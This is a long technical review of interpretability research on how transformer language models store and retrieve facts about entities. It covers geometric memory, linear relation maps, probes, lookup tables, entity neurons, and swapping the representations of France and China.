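In the models described so far, a subject's vector contains facts about that subject. The positions of the vectors relative to each other could carry information as well. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied models that memorise graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. They distinguished two ways of computing the score that a model gives to node v when it sees node u:

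associative memory: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Here Φ(u) is the vector of node u. In associative memory, W is again a sum of outer products, one for each edge, so only pairs that the model saw together get a high score. The vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and don't encode the graph. Geometric memory encodes the graph in the vectors themselves, by giving neighbouring nodes similar vectors, and has no such matrix.

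Take four countries, each of which borders the next: Portugal, Spain, France and Germany. Let their vectors be (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.35, 0.94). Any two neighbours have a dot product of about 0.8. Portugal's dot product is 0.28 with France and −0.35 with Germany, so the scores also fall with the number of borders between two countries. A model could learn these vectors from the three borders alone and would then have information about Portugal and Germany, which never appeared together. With associative memory, Portugal would score about zero with both France and Germany. (In the geometric formula each country scores highest with itself, so a real network needs some extra component to suppress that answer.)

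The main experiment used path-star graphs, in which thousands of separate chains start from one central node. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers to name the neighbours of every node. For 75% of the chains, they also trained the models to write out the route from the centre when given the chain's last node. They tested the models on the remaining chains, whose edges the models had seen one at a time but never as a route. The first step is the hard one, because the model has to choose among 5,000 or 10,000 chains. After that, each node has only one possible successor.

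A model that could only look up edges would have to start at the last node and trace the chain back one edge at a time before writing anything. Training on the first step rewards only the complete sequence of lookups, so the model gets no signal for learning the intermediate ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the task should therefore become exponentially harder to learn as the chain gets longer. Yet models trained only on edges and first steps chose the right first step on unseen chains with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes. Guessing would succeed once in several thousand attempts. When the researchers froze the node vectors, the same kind of model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

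Geometric memory makes the task much easier. If all the nodes of a chain have similar vectors, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector is closest to that of the last node. In the trained models, the vectors of a chain's first and last nodes were indeed closer to each other than to those of other chains. The facts had to be in the weights for this to work. When the researchers put the graph in the prompt instead, transformers performed at chance, even on graphs with only two to twenty chains.

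The title includes "unclear why" because the usual explanations for such structure fail. The arrangement appeared even when the model trained on edges alone, so the need to find routes does not explain it. A shortage of space cannot be the reason either, since small networks with frozen vectors memorised all the edges of small test graphs by lookup. A lookup is also no harder to learn. In a wide network, gradient descent found one in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took a hundred or more. Geometric memory need not be more compact, either. A lookup takes space in proportion to the number of edges and a geometric memory in proportion to the number of nodes, and a path-star or a ring has about as many edges as nodes.

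The researchers have part of an answer. They trained a minimal network made up of only one table of vectors, used for both input and output. Its vectors converged to the graph's leading eigenvectors, which are patterns of values that change gradually from one node to the next, even though the network had room for many more patterns. But this network cannot form an ordinary lookup, so the result does not explain why larger models, which can form one, so often end up with a geometric arrangement.

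Networks don't always form this geometry. In one of the team's experiments on a ring of nodes, a network stored the edges purely by lookup. Its vectors had started from random numbers with a typical size of 1 instead of 0.02, and it trained at a low learning rate. Raising the learning rate, or adding a penalty on large weights, brought the geometry back. Training settings unrelated to the facts can therefore determine how a model stores them.

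Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found no sign of such geometry in several kinds of graph. They trained transformers to name a successor of each node in 60-node graphs, which the models did with at least 99.9% accuracy. For every pair of nodes, they compared the distance between the model's internal vectors with the number of steps between the nodes. The rank correlation was 0.04 for chains and rings, 0.33 for graphs in which every node has three connections, and 0.63 for "small-world" graphs, which combine local connections with a few long-range ones. They conclude that memorisation alone does not produce geometry, which they think appears when the graph and the task leave few equally good ways to arrange the nodes. A ring leaves many, because all its nodes have the same role.

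The two groups disagree about rings, but they also measured different things. Reddy and colleagues' figures describe the final layer, where a node's vector has to help predict the node that follows it, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues mostly examined the vectors in the embedding table. Noroozizadeh's group also saw models that placed neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. They count this as geometric memory because a suitable probe can still recover the distances, but a simple comparison of distances could miss it.

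This dispute matters little for most facts about France. Noroozizadeh and colleagues write that the associative view is enough to explain how transformers store unconnected facts, and that the geometric view is needed only when facts depend on each other. They also doubt that their results carry over easily to natural language, where names have several tokens and the same relation appears in many wordings.

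### Whether a fact attaches to a name

Older experiments used names several tokens long and ordinary sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, filling in one of about 50 templates for each sentence, and trained 12-layer models on these texts. They then trained the models further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The training data had included the other half's biographies but no questions about them.

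With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered few of the test questions. Larger models and more passes through the data didn't help. Varied texts did:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, with the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded identically, with the sentences in random order | 70% |
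| Five, worded differently, with the sentences in random order | 96.6% |

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li ran biographies through the trained models and used probes to predict each attribute from the last layer at various points in the text. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, birth city, university and subject works at Meta, rather than that Anya does. Birth date, which always came straight after the name, was the only attribute the model answered questions about fairly well, at 33%. In the model trained on five varied biographies, probes could identify all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy before the text had mentioned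 any of them.

Whether the key was the entity alone or the entity with something else depended on the training texts. When every text about Anya listed the same facts in the same order, the earlier facts were part of the key. Shuffling the sentences made those facts unreliable as cues, and only the name still worked. The city of work shows a milder form of the same effect. The employer fully determines the city, and models tended to link the two when the employer came first. This link is useful, but a model with it may fail when asked directly which city Anya works in.

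In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name. Probes predicted the person's attributes from the name, and their accuracy closely matched the model's later accuracy at answering questions. Since the input contained no relation, the attributes look like a bundle keyed by the entity. But the probes also made small trainable changes to the model's embedding layer, which could in principle have indicated which attribute to retrieve, as a relation would. The test also shows only a correlation, whereas Ravfogel's team changed the vectors and observed the answers.

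Training a model on varied texts about some people also improved its recall of facts about others. Adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and training the model on questions about them, raised accuracy from 4.4% to 86.8% for people whose own biographies were not varied. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The benefit makes sense if the model learns from the celebrities to store facts where a shared mechanism can retrieve them, and then stores facts about everyone this way. Probes supported this explanation, since the other people's attributes became easier to predict from their names. If the model stored facts as unrelated table entries, there would be no reason to expect the benefit.

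The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with a single biography each. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, similarly found that training on facts and questions together integrated the facts better. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their results also held with billion-parameter models and 20 million invented people.

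These results help reconcile the evidence on real models. Web texts describe France in many ways and orders, which should lead a model to link its attributes to its name. The model may be able to recite, but not use, facts about a minor official who appears in one document, copied many times. One model could therefore have something like an entity state for France and only memorised passages for the official.

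### A model with a lookup table built in

Another way to learn what ordinary layers do is to give a model a real lookup table and see which of their functions the table takes over. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* with a module called Engram. They trained it on 262 billion tokens of ordinary text, so they did not control the facts, but they knew where the table was and could switch it off.

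At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and converts each group into row numbers in a large table. It retrieves the vectors in those rows and compares them with the current vector in the residual stream. The better they match, the more of the retrieved information it adds to the stream. This comparison is necessary because the lookup uses only those few tokens and can retrieve vectors that are wrong for the context.

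The main model had 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. It was compared with a model that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation but had no table. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which divide their MLP layers into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. In the main model, the table replaced some of these parts.

An ordinary transformer can take several layers to identify the person that a name of several tokens refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), cited by Cheng and colleagues, had a language model describe its own internal vector at "Wales", the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described a country in the first three layers and a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and identified Diana only in layer 6. A lookup table that recognises "Princess of Wales" can supply much of this information at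 once.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the table mainly frees early layers for other work, which in effect makes the network deeper. Comparing the models with and without the table supports this. At the last token of names, the vectors in layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without it. In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and helped less the deeper it was placed. The table also raised scores by 5 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but by only 1.9 and 0.2 points on TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of trivia questions. The model without the table had evidently stored most of the same facts.

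When the researchers switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. The result is consistent with this, but later layers may also rely on the table to recognise names, in which case removing it would prevent them from retrieving facts that they store themselves. The model also never trained without the table, so some of the loss may come from removing it suddenly.

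The design also leaves open what the keys are. In "Princess of Wales", all three tokens belong to the name, so the table would supply a bundle for that title whatever the question is. But in "The capital of France is", the last three tokens at "France" are "capital of France". A row for that phrase could contain "Paris", which would make it a lookup keyed by entity and relation. In "France has its capital in", no three consecutive tokens contain both "France" and "capital", so the model would need another route to the answer. The table can hold both kinds of entry, and the model may use whichever fits the wording.

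## Reading attributes from an entity's internal vector

Experiments with invented facts show that training can store an entity's attributes in its vector. Researchers don't choose the facts or simplify the layers in an ordinary language model, so they have to look for the attributes after training. Most look at the last token of the entity's name, where the model has processed the whole name but often no words about the relation yet.

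### Translating the vector into words

In a 2023 study, Geva and colleagues examined recall in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). For each model, they collected about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They took the vector at the last token of the entity's name and applied the model's usual last step to it, as if it had come from the final layer, to rank the whole vocabulary. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

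To measure this, the researchers retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about each entity, removed common words, and calculated the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that appeared in the remaining text. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to almost 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at the name's last token than at the other positions they checked. Most of the information was not already in the token embeddings, since the rate for the average of a name's embedding vectors was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

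The researchers then deleted the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at the name's last token. In GPT-2, deleting early MLP outputs reduced the rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while deleting attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%, so early MLP layers do most of the enrichment.

The rate counts words related to the entity, even if they don't correspond to correct facts about it. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So a vector can have a high rate without specifying which country he governed.

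### Blocking attention to find the order of steps

Geva's team also tested when the last position uses the name by blocking its attention to the name in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the entity does, and this trend held whether the name or the relation came first in the sentence. Agarwal's later replacement experiments showed the same order in newer models.

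The order alone does not show what information moves, so the team also translated each attention layer's output at the last position into words. In 68% of GPT-2's sentences, the top word for at least one attention layer was the model's answer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. In the entity's own vector, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so attention doesn't just pass on whatever is most prominent there.

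It may, however, supply the attribute itself rather than pick out one that is already there. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights linked a token of the name to the answer. Some heads held hundreds of such links. These heads are associative memories, so what reads the entity state can itself be a lookup table. If a head links "France" to "Paris", the vector at "France" must identify the country but doesn't need to contain its capital.

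Enrichment matters for this step. When the researchers gave the attention layers early versions of the name's vectors, the share of sentences with an extracted answer fell by up to half. But these early vectors may not yet encode which entity a name of several tokens refers to, so the drop could occur either because enrichment adds attributes or because it only identifies the entity.

### An attempt to explain enrichment neuron by neuron

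In 2023, another group of researchers tried to find out exactly how early layers look up facts. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

Much of the model can be removed without losing the answer. For two-token names, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the surname's position. Five MLP layers then turn the combined tokens into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. This reduced model was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes. Because it uses only the name, it is a lookup keyed by the entity alone, not by the entity and relation together.

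The researchers tried to explain the five MLP layers and mostly failed. Their simplest idea was that individual neurons recognise a full name and write the sport in one step. The layers could then work independently, but cutting the connections between them spoiled the result. They also considered whether the first few layers give every name an arbitrary code, which later layers use to look up the sport. A probe should then find nothing about sport in the first few layers, but its accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer.

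"Fact Finding" (Nanda et al., 2023) concludes that there may be little to explain about how a model's early layers look up facts. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help predict that George Brett played baseball, so training has no general rule to find and can spread the lookup table across the weights in any way that works. The paper recommends treating the early layers as a table that produces a vector for each entity, and studying those vectors instead. The evidence for its conclusion is limited, because 1,500 facts leave the behaviour of 50,000 neurons largely undetermined.

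### One linear map per relation

If the vector contains the attributes, reading one of them might take only simple arithmetic. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single matrix can replace everything a model does between the entity's vector and its answer. Let s be the vector at the name's last token in a middle layer. Let o be the vector at the last position after the final layer, from which the model predicts the answer. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

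o ≈ W s + b

Such a map is called a linear relational embedding. Hernandez's team derived it from the model by differentiation rather than training it on facts. For example, the single-number function F(s) = s² has a slope of 6 at s = 3, so near that point it is roughly 9 + 6(s − 3). At 3.1 this gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. The approximation is accurate far from its starting point only if the function is nearly straight.

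For vectors, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in each number of s on each number of o. Let F be the model's own computation of o from s, and Jᵢ its Jacobian at example entity i. Then

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ

The researchers averaged over eight entities per relation. They then multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, because the average underestimated how strongly the output depends on the entity.

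A map counts as faithful here if it gives the same first token as the full model for entities outside the eight examples. Only facts that the model gets right are included. Of 47 relations in GPT-J, almost half had a faithfulness above 60%. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Maps from the entity's embedding did much worse than maps from its enriched vector.

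For the relation "plays the sport of", the maps worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. They did not fail when the prompt left out the words for the relation and "basketball" came straight after "LeBron James". Hernandez's team suggests that later layers at the name erase information about the entity in favour of predicting the next word.

A faithful map shows that the step from vector to answer is simple, but the vector still may not contain the answer. W comes from the model's later layers, which may store facts themselves, and a linear memory is a matrix, as W is. If an attention head links each country to its capital, the Jacobian includes those links, even for countries not among the eight examples. The vector at "France" could then identify the country, and W could supply "Paris".

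### Maps that extract coarse properties

A matrix that turns countries into capitals seems to be how the model represents the relation "capital of". Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's matrix to the entities of every other relation. If a matrix encoded one specific relation, it should fail on the others.

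Many maps also worked on relations other than their own. Three of them read the gender stereotypically associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits. These maps were interchangeable, each with a success rate of around 65% on all three kinds of entity. The occupation map even did better on character traits than the character trait map did. In a larger set of 79 relations, which the researchers designed to overlap, maps worked for each other when their relations shared a property such as country or gender, and generally failed when the relations shared nothing.

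Some overlaps were superficial. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, because many superlatives begin with the same token as the basic adjective. Another group of maps apparently just copied part of the name, which is enough to identify the mathematician a theorem is named after.

Christ's team concludes that the maps extract coarse properties rather than specific relations. This also explains why the maps can be compressed so much. Stored separately, the 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries, but a shared structure with fewer than one million parameters fitted the facts better than the matrices derived from Jacobians. The shared structure did less well on entities outside the training data, answering correctly 42% of the time over the 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

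For France, this suggests a reader for something like "city in this country" instead of one for "capital of". The same reader could help retrieve the capital, the largest city and the location of a company's headquarters. Another part of the model would have to determine whether the answer is Paris, Lyon or Marseille.

### Predicting which relations are readable

Rohweder and colleagues asked why linear maps work for some relations and not others. In OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they could largely predict a map's faithfulness without using the relation.

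Their tool, the entity lens, is also a Jacobian, but they compute it with the neutral prompt "France is known for", using other entities of the same type as examples. When applied to the vector for France, it ranks what the model is ready to produce about the country. The researchers then check where the model's answer to a specific question appears in this ranking. Across 28 relations, the answer's typical position had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's map.

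| Relation | Faithfulness of the linear map | Median rank of the answer in the entity lens |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 100% | 17 |
| Continent of a landmark | 92% | 270 |
| Capital of a country | 87.5% | 7 |
| Currency of a country | 40% | 31,000 |
| Father of a person | 7.5% | 5,100 |
| CEO of a company | 5% | 32,000 |

The figures for languages and capitals each come from fewer than ten test countries. Even so, the table shows that some facts about an entity are easier to read from its vector than others. For France, "French" and "Paris" should be easy to read, but "euro" should not. Rohweder's team takes this as evidence that readability depends more on how strongly an entity evokes an attribute than on the type of relation.

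A map can also look faithful because an attribute has few possible answers, such as the gender of a name or the continent of a landmark. Parents and CEOs are hard to predict because nearly every entity has a different answer. Controlling for the number of entities per answer raised the correlation slightly, to 0.76.

In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In one of them, Qwen3 8B, translating the entity's vector into words predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. The attributes rate of Geva's team did not help predict faithfulness in any of the seven models, with correlations between −0.55 and about zero. Counting the related words in a vector therefore does little to predict which relations a linear map can read from it.

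The lens is also much better at comparing relations than at predicting individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between the lens and the map was only 0.24. Ambiguous names are one reason. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" near the top, apparently because the model associates the surname with the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

Each map's output is the sum of an "anchor", which is the same for every entity, and a term that depends on the entity. In a further experiment, the researchers tested these parts on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil, and for which the model could name both cities. The map for capitals produced the correct capital for 12 of them. When the researchers replaced its entity term with the one from the map for largest cities, it still produced 12 capitals, but the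 anchor alone produced none.

The entity term seems to contribute a country's prominent cities, whichever of the two questions it comes from, and the anchor shifts the answer towards the capital. This agrees with the coarse properties that Christ's team found. The entity term from the neutral prompt worked less well as a substitute, producing seven capitals. It contains some of the needed information about the country, but the question's words add more.

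### Probes tested on new entities

Because a Jacobian can include facts from later layers, a probe trained only on the entity's vector is a useful comparison. Ravfogel and colleagues trained such probes on five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, using facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the vector at the name's last token to the output vector the model uses to score the answer's first token. They fitted the map on 80% of the entities and tested it on the rest.

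The probes did well on test entities they had never seen, where a stored table of answers would not help. The researchers scored each probe by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, so first place counted 1 and second place counted 0.5. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for people and between 0.44 and 0.58 for the other categories. The best layers were roughly 50–80% of the way through the network.

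The team repeated the test in three models with T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only facts that each model could recall. The right answer ranked first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

These results are better evidence than the Jacobian maps that the vector itself contains attributes, but the probes may still be making educated guesses. A probe may learn that certain surnames go with certain native languages or birthplaces, then apply this to a person about whom the model has stored no facts. Probes that used only the embedding of the name's last token already scored 0.44 for people. Some of the rise to 0.69 must come from the layers above, but those layers add the person's first name as well as any stored facts. Ravfogel's team describes the evidence from pretrained models as correlational, unlike the evidence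 from their small models.

### Partial answers that add up

A linear map describes the whole path from name to answer. *Summing Up the Facts* examined the components along that path, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the model's last step is nearly linear, so the researchers could calculate how much each component raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. They also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it copied from. They call a head a subject head if at least ten times as much of its effect on the right answer comes from the subject as from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse is true.

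In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head promotes "basketball" even though the prompt asks for a country. Some subject heads extract only one kind of attribute, as this one does, while others extract several related ones, such as a country's cities and its currency. For "has the capital city", relation heads raise the scores of cities around the world, and the subject has little effect on which ones. MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of many possible answers, without favouring the right one.

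The researchers compare adding up such contributions to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, a second adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 18 and −0.5 for 8. It is positive exactly when the number is divisible by 6, although neither component could test for this alone.

Neither the lookup account nor the entity-state account describes this mechanism well. The MLP layers at the last position, where one would expect a lookup keyed by entity and relation to take place, promote capitals in general. Subject heads depend on an enriched vector, as the entity-state account predicts, but the relation does not determine which attributes they extract. Only mixed heads, which favour the right answer, come close to extracting just the requested attribute.

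The evidence for the additive picture comes from a small set of handwritten facts, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They also saw signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. But the additive picture fits well with Rohweder's experiment, in which a map's output splits into a part for the entity and a part for the relation.

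Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation instead of the attribute. They recorded what each attention head adds just before the model writes the second entity of a sentence, then trained linear probes to distinguish five kinds of relation, using five examples of each. In four Llama and Qwen models, the probes were about 90% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing.

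The probe's accuracy in identifying the relation fell to about 65% when it used only what the heads copied from the last token of the first entity. Most of the evidence about the relation therefore comes from other words, as expected if the model carries the relation separately from the entity. What the heads copy from the name still differs between relations. This may be because they extract different attributes depending on the relation, but some relations also occur only with certain kinds of entity, and a probe could identify those relations from the kind of entity without selective extraction.

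### From readable to used

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it can also seem to find information that isn't there. Some apparent successes come from the scoring, because nearly all these studies compare only the first token of an answer. For the universities people attended, OLMo 3 predicted "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match those predictions without identifying any university. Two relations about presidents' birth and election years initially had a faithfulness of 100% because the model and the map both produced a space before the number. After Rohweder's team corrected this, the figures fell to 74% and 79%. Without the correction, their main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

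*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Faithfulness can be too high when the model and the map both keep returning the same default answer for a relation. The differences in faithfulness between relations were still consistent with a separate measure of how well a linear map fits the internal vectors, and the two measures correlated at 0.86 or more in each model.

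A trained probe can also learn the task itself rather than detect information already in the model. Researchers therefore compare it with a probe trained on a control task, or limit how much it can learn. Ravfogel's team used frozen vectors in their small models as such a control, but a pretrained model has no frozen version to compare against. Hernandez's team avoided the problem by not training a probe, but their results also include whatever information the later layers store.

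Word statistics offer another explanation for readable attributes. "France" and "Paris" often appear in the same texts, so a model can predict words better by making "Paris" more likely after "France", whether or not it represents Paris as the capital of France. According to Rohweder and colleagues, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear maps are more faithful when subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. Rohweder's team tested this on OLMo 3, whose training data are public. The number of documents that mention both subject and object correlated with faithfulness at 0.46. The frequency of the object alone correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.57, and the entity lens more strongly still.

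Co-occurrence is therefore part of the explanation but probably not all of it. It is also compatible with an entity state, since a model has to learn an entity's attributes from texts that mention them. For the 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the linear map sometimes wrongly gave a famous associated city, such as Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco or Geneva for Switzerland. The model itself answered all of these correctly, so it must use something that the map misses, either in the vector or in later layers.

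The same is true of facts that a linear map can't extract. GPT-J can name many companies' CEOs, so it must retrieve them somehow. Hernandez's team suggests that there are too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly, and that several layers may be involved. A linear map would also fail if the model used a late lookup keyed by company and relation, or if the vector contained the attribute in a form that only a nonlinear function could extract. Failure to extract a fact linearly is therefore weak evidence against an entity state.

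In other cases, an attribute is readable but does not determine the answer. Hernandez's team wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. The model usually repeated the falsehood, and its top answer was true for only 2% of the 11,891 prompts. When the researchers applied the linear map to the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and was among the top three in 71%.

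To test whether a model uses what a map reads, one has to change the vector. Hernandez's team ran their maps backwards. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar, so they calculated the change in the vector for Davis that should turn the answer from one instrument to the other:

change in s = W⁻¹ (o for Stevens − o for Davis)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which W has little effect. They added the change to the vector and checked whether the model now answered "guitar". Relations with more faithful maps were easier to edit, with a correlation of 0.84. For almost all relations, editing succeeded more often than reading. On selected relations, it worked about as well as inserting the whole vector for Stevens.

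This is good evidence that the model uses the directions the map picks out. It is less certain that the edit changed only one attribute. The calculation approximates the whole difference between two people as far as it affects one answer, and the researchers measured only that answer. If Davis's birthplace had also moved towards Stevens's, the edit would have changed who the vector stands for.

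## Suppressing, activating and swapping whole entities

If a vector stands for a whole entity, changing it should change every answer about that entity. When an experimenter replaces the model's internal representation of France with that of China, without changing the questions, the answers should become Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If only the capital changes, the experimenter has probably changed something the model uses only for capitals.

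In the fan-out test, the same change to the model's internal state has to alter the answers to different questions about an entity. The content of the change also matters, because a vector that already points towards "Beijing" could produce that answer without any later component using China's identity. The test shows whether different questions share a representation of the entity, but not where the attributes are stored, so a model that passes may still store its facts in separate entries.

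### Neurons for single entities

Yona and colleagues tried the test on very small representations, the entity cells. To find a candidate in Qwen2.5-7B, they used phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised the activations using 399 generic prompts, so that 0 is a neuron's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Then they scored each neuron:

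stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation across phrases

A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 5, it scores 20, and with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, it scores 8. The highest-scoring neuron is therefore one that responds both strongly and consistently. For 198 of 200 popular entities, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

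Some neurons will look stable by chance in this search, because the model has about 530,000 neurons and Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity. They therefore suppressed each candidate by multiplying its activation by numbers down to −3, and checked whether this impaired recall of its entity. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's candidate neuron by −3, the score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidates, suppression substantially reduced recall of the entity and the model otherwise kept working.

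Multiplying the neuron's output by −3 reverses it and triples its strength, whereas switching the neuron off would only remove it. The reversed output could push the vector away from Obama even if many other neurons also identify him. So the test shows that the neuron's output affects what the model recalls about Obama, but it is weaker evidence that the neuron is necessary for that recall.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced the name in each question with "X", so that "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" became "Who is the spouse of X?" They then set the vector at "X" to the average over many entities and raised the activation of Obama's cell. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. A correct answer was among the model's top five tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell or none at all.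 Adding the next most stable neurons hardly helped, since one neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities and five were enough for 42.

The 63.3% is probably higher than it would be under ordinary conditions, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from the average, and kept the best. But the gap between the right cell and the wrong one is too large for that choice to explain fully.

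This result fits parts of both accounts. An entity cell is a lookup with a single key and a single value, but that value gives access to several facts, and the rest of the sentence specifies that the question is about the spouse. This contradicts a model in which every lookup needs both the entity and the relation, but fits one in which an early lookup produces an entity state. The value may contain Obama's attributes, or it may only identify Obama so that later layers can retrieve them. Yona and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since they describe the cells as giving access to facts stored in many other parts of the model.

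Some cells may also respond to words instead of entities. In the published list, Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. Suppressing the shared cell impaired recall of both entities in the first two pairs. But New York and New York City have different cells, and the Paris cell responds to the city's name in several scripts, so word matching cannot explain all the results.

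The clearest results come from one model. Its instruction-tuned version, which went through further training to follow requests, had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. Models from other developers gave much weaker results:

| Model | Cells whose suppression impaired recall (of 200) | Of these, cells whose activation restored recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
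| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a cell also affected the control entity, so the effect was less specific than in Qwen. The other models may spread each entity over many neurons, in which case a search for single neurons would miss the entity state. Testing for that requires changing a direction in the residual stream, regardless of which neurons write to it.

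### Replacing France with China

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found the directions with a method called the Jacobian lens. Like the linear maps of Hernandez's team, it uses an average of Jacobians, but it averages over a thousand passages of ordinary text instead of examples of one relation, and includes the effect on later tokens as well as the current one. If J is the average for some layer, and u(France) is the output vector that the model uses to score the token "France", then

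v(France) = Jᵀ u(France)

v(France) is the direction in that layer that, averaged over many contexts, most raises the score of "France" at the current position or later in the text. Its definition doesn't use "Paris", "French" or "Europe", although v(France) may still overlap with their vectors.

To swap two countries, the researchers measured how much of v(France) and how much of v(China) the residual vector contained, and exchanged the two amounts. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and the vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), where the numbers are the amounts of France, China and everything else. The swap turns it into (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The researchers also tried doubling each change, which gives (−0.7, 1.7, 0.5) and is no longer a simple exchange, because the vector now points away from France.

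They applied the same swap to several sentences about France, at every token and in a band of middle layers. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the currency also changed to the yuan.

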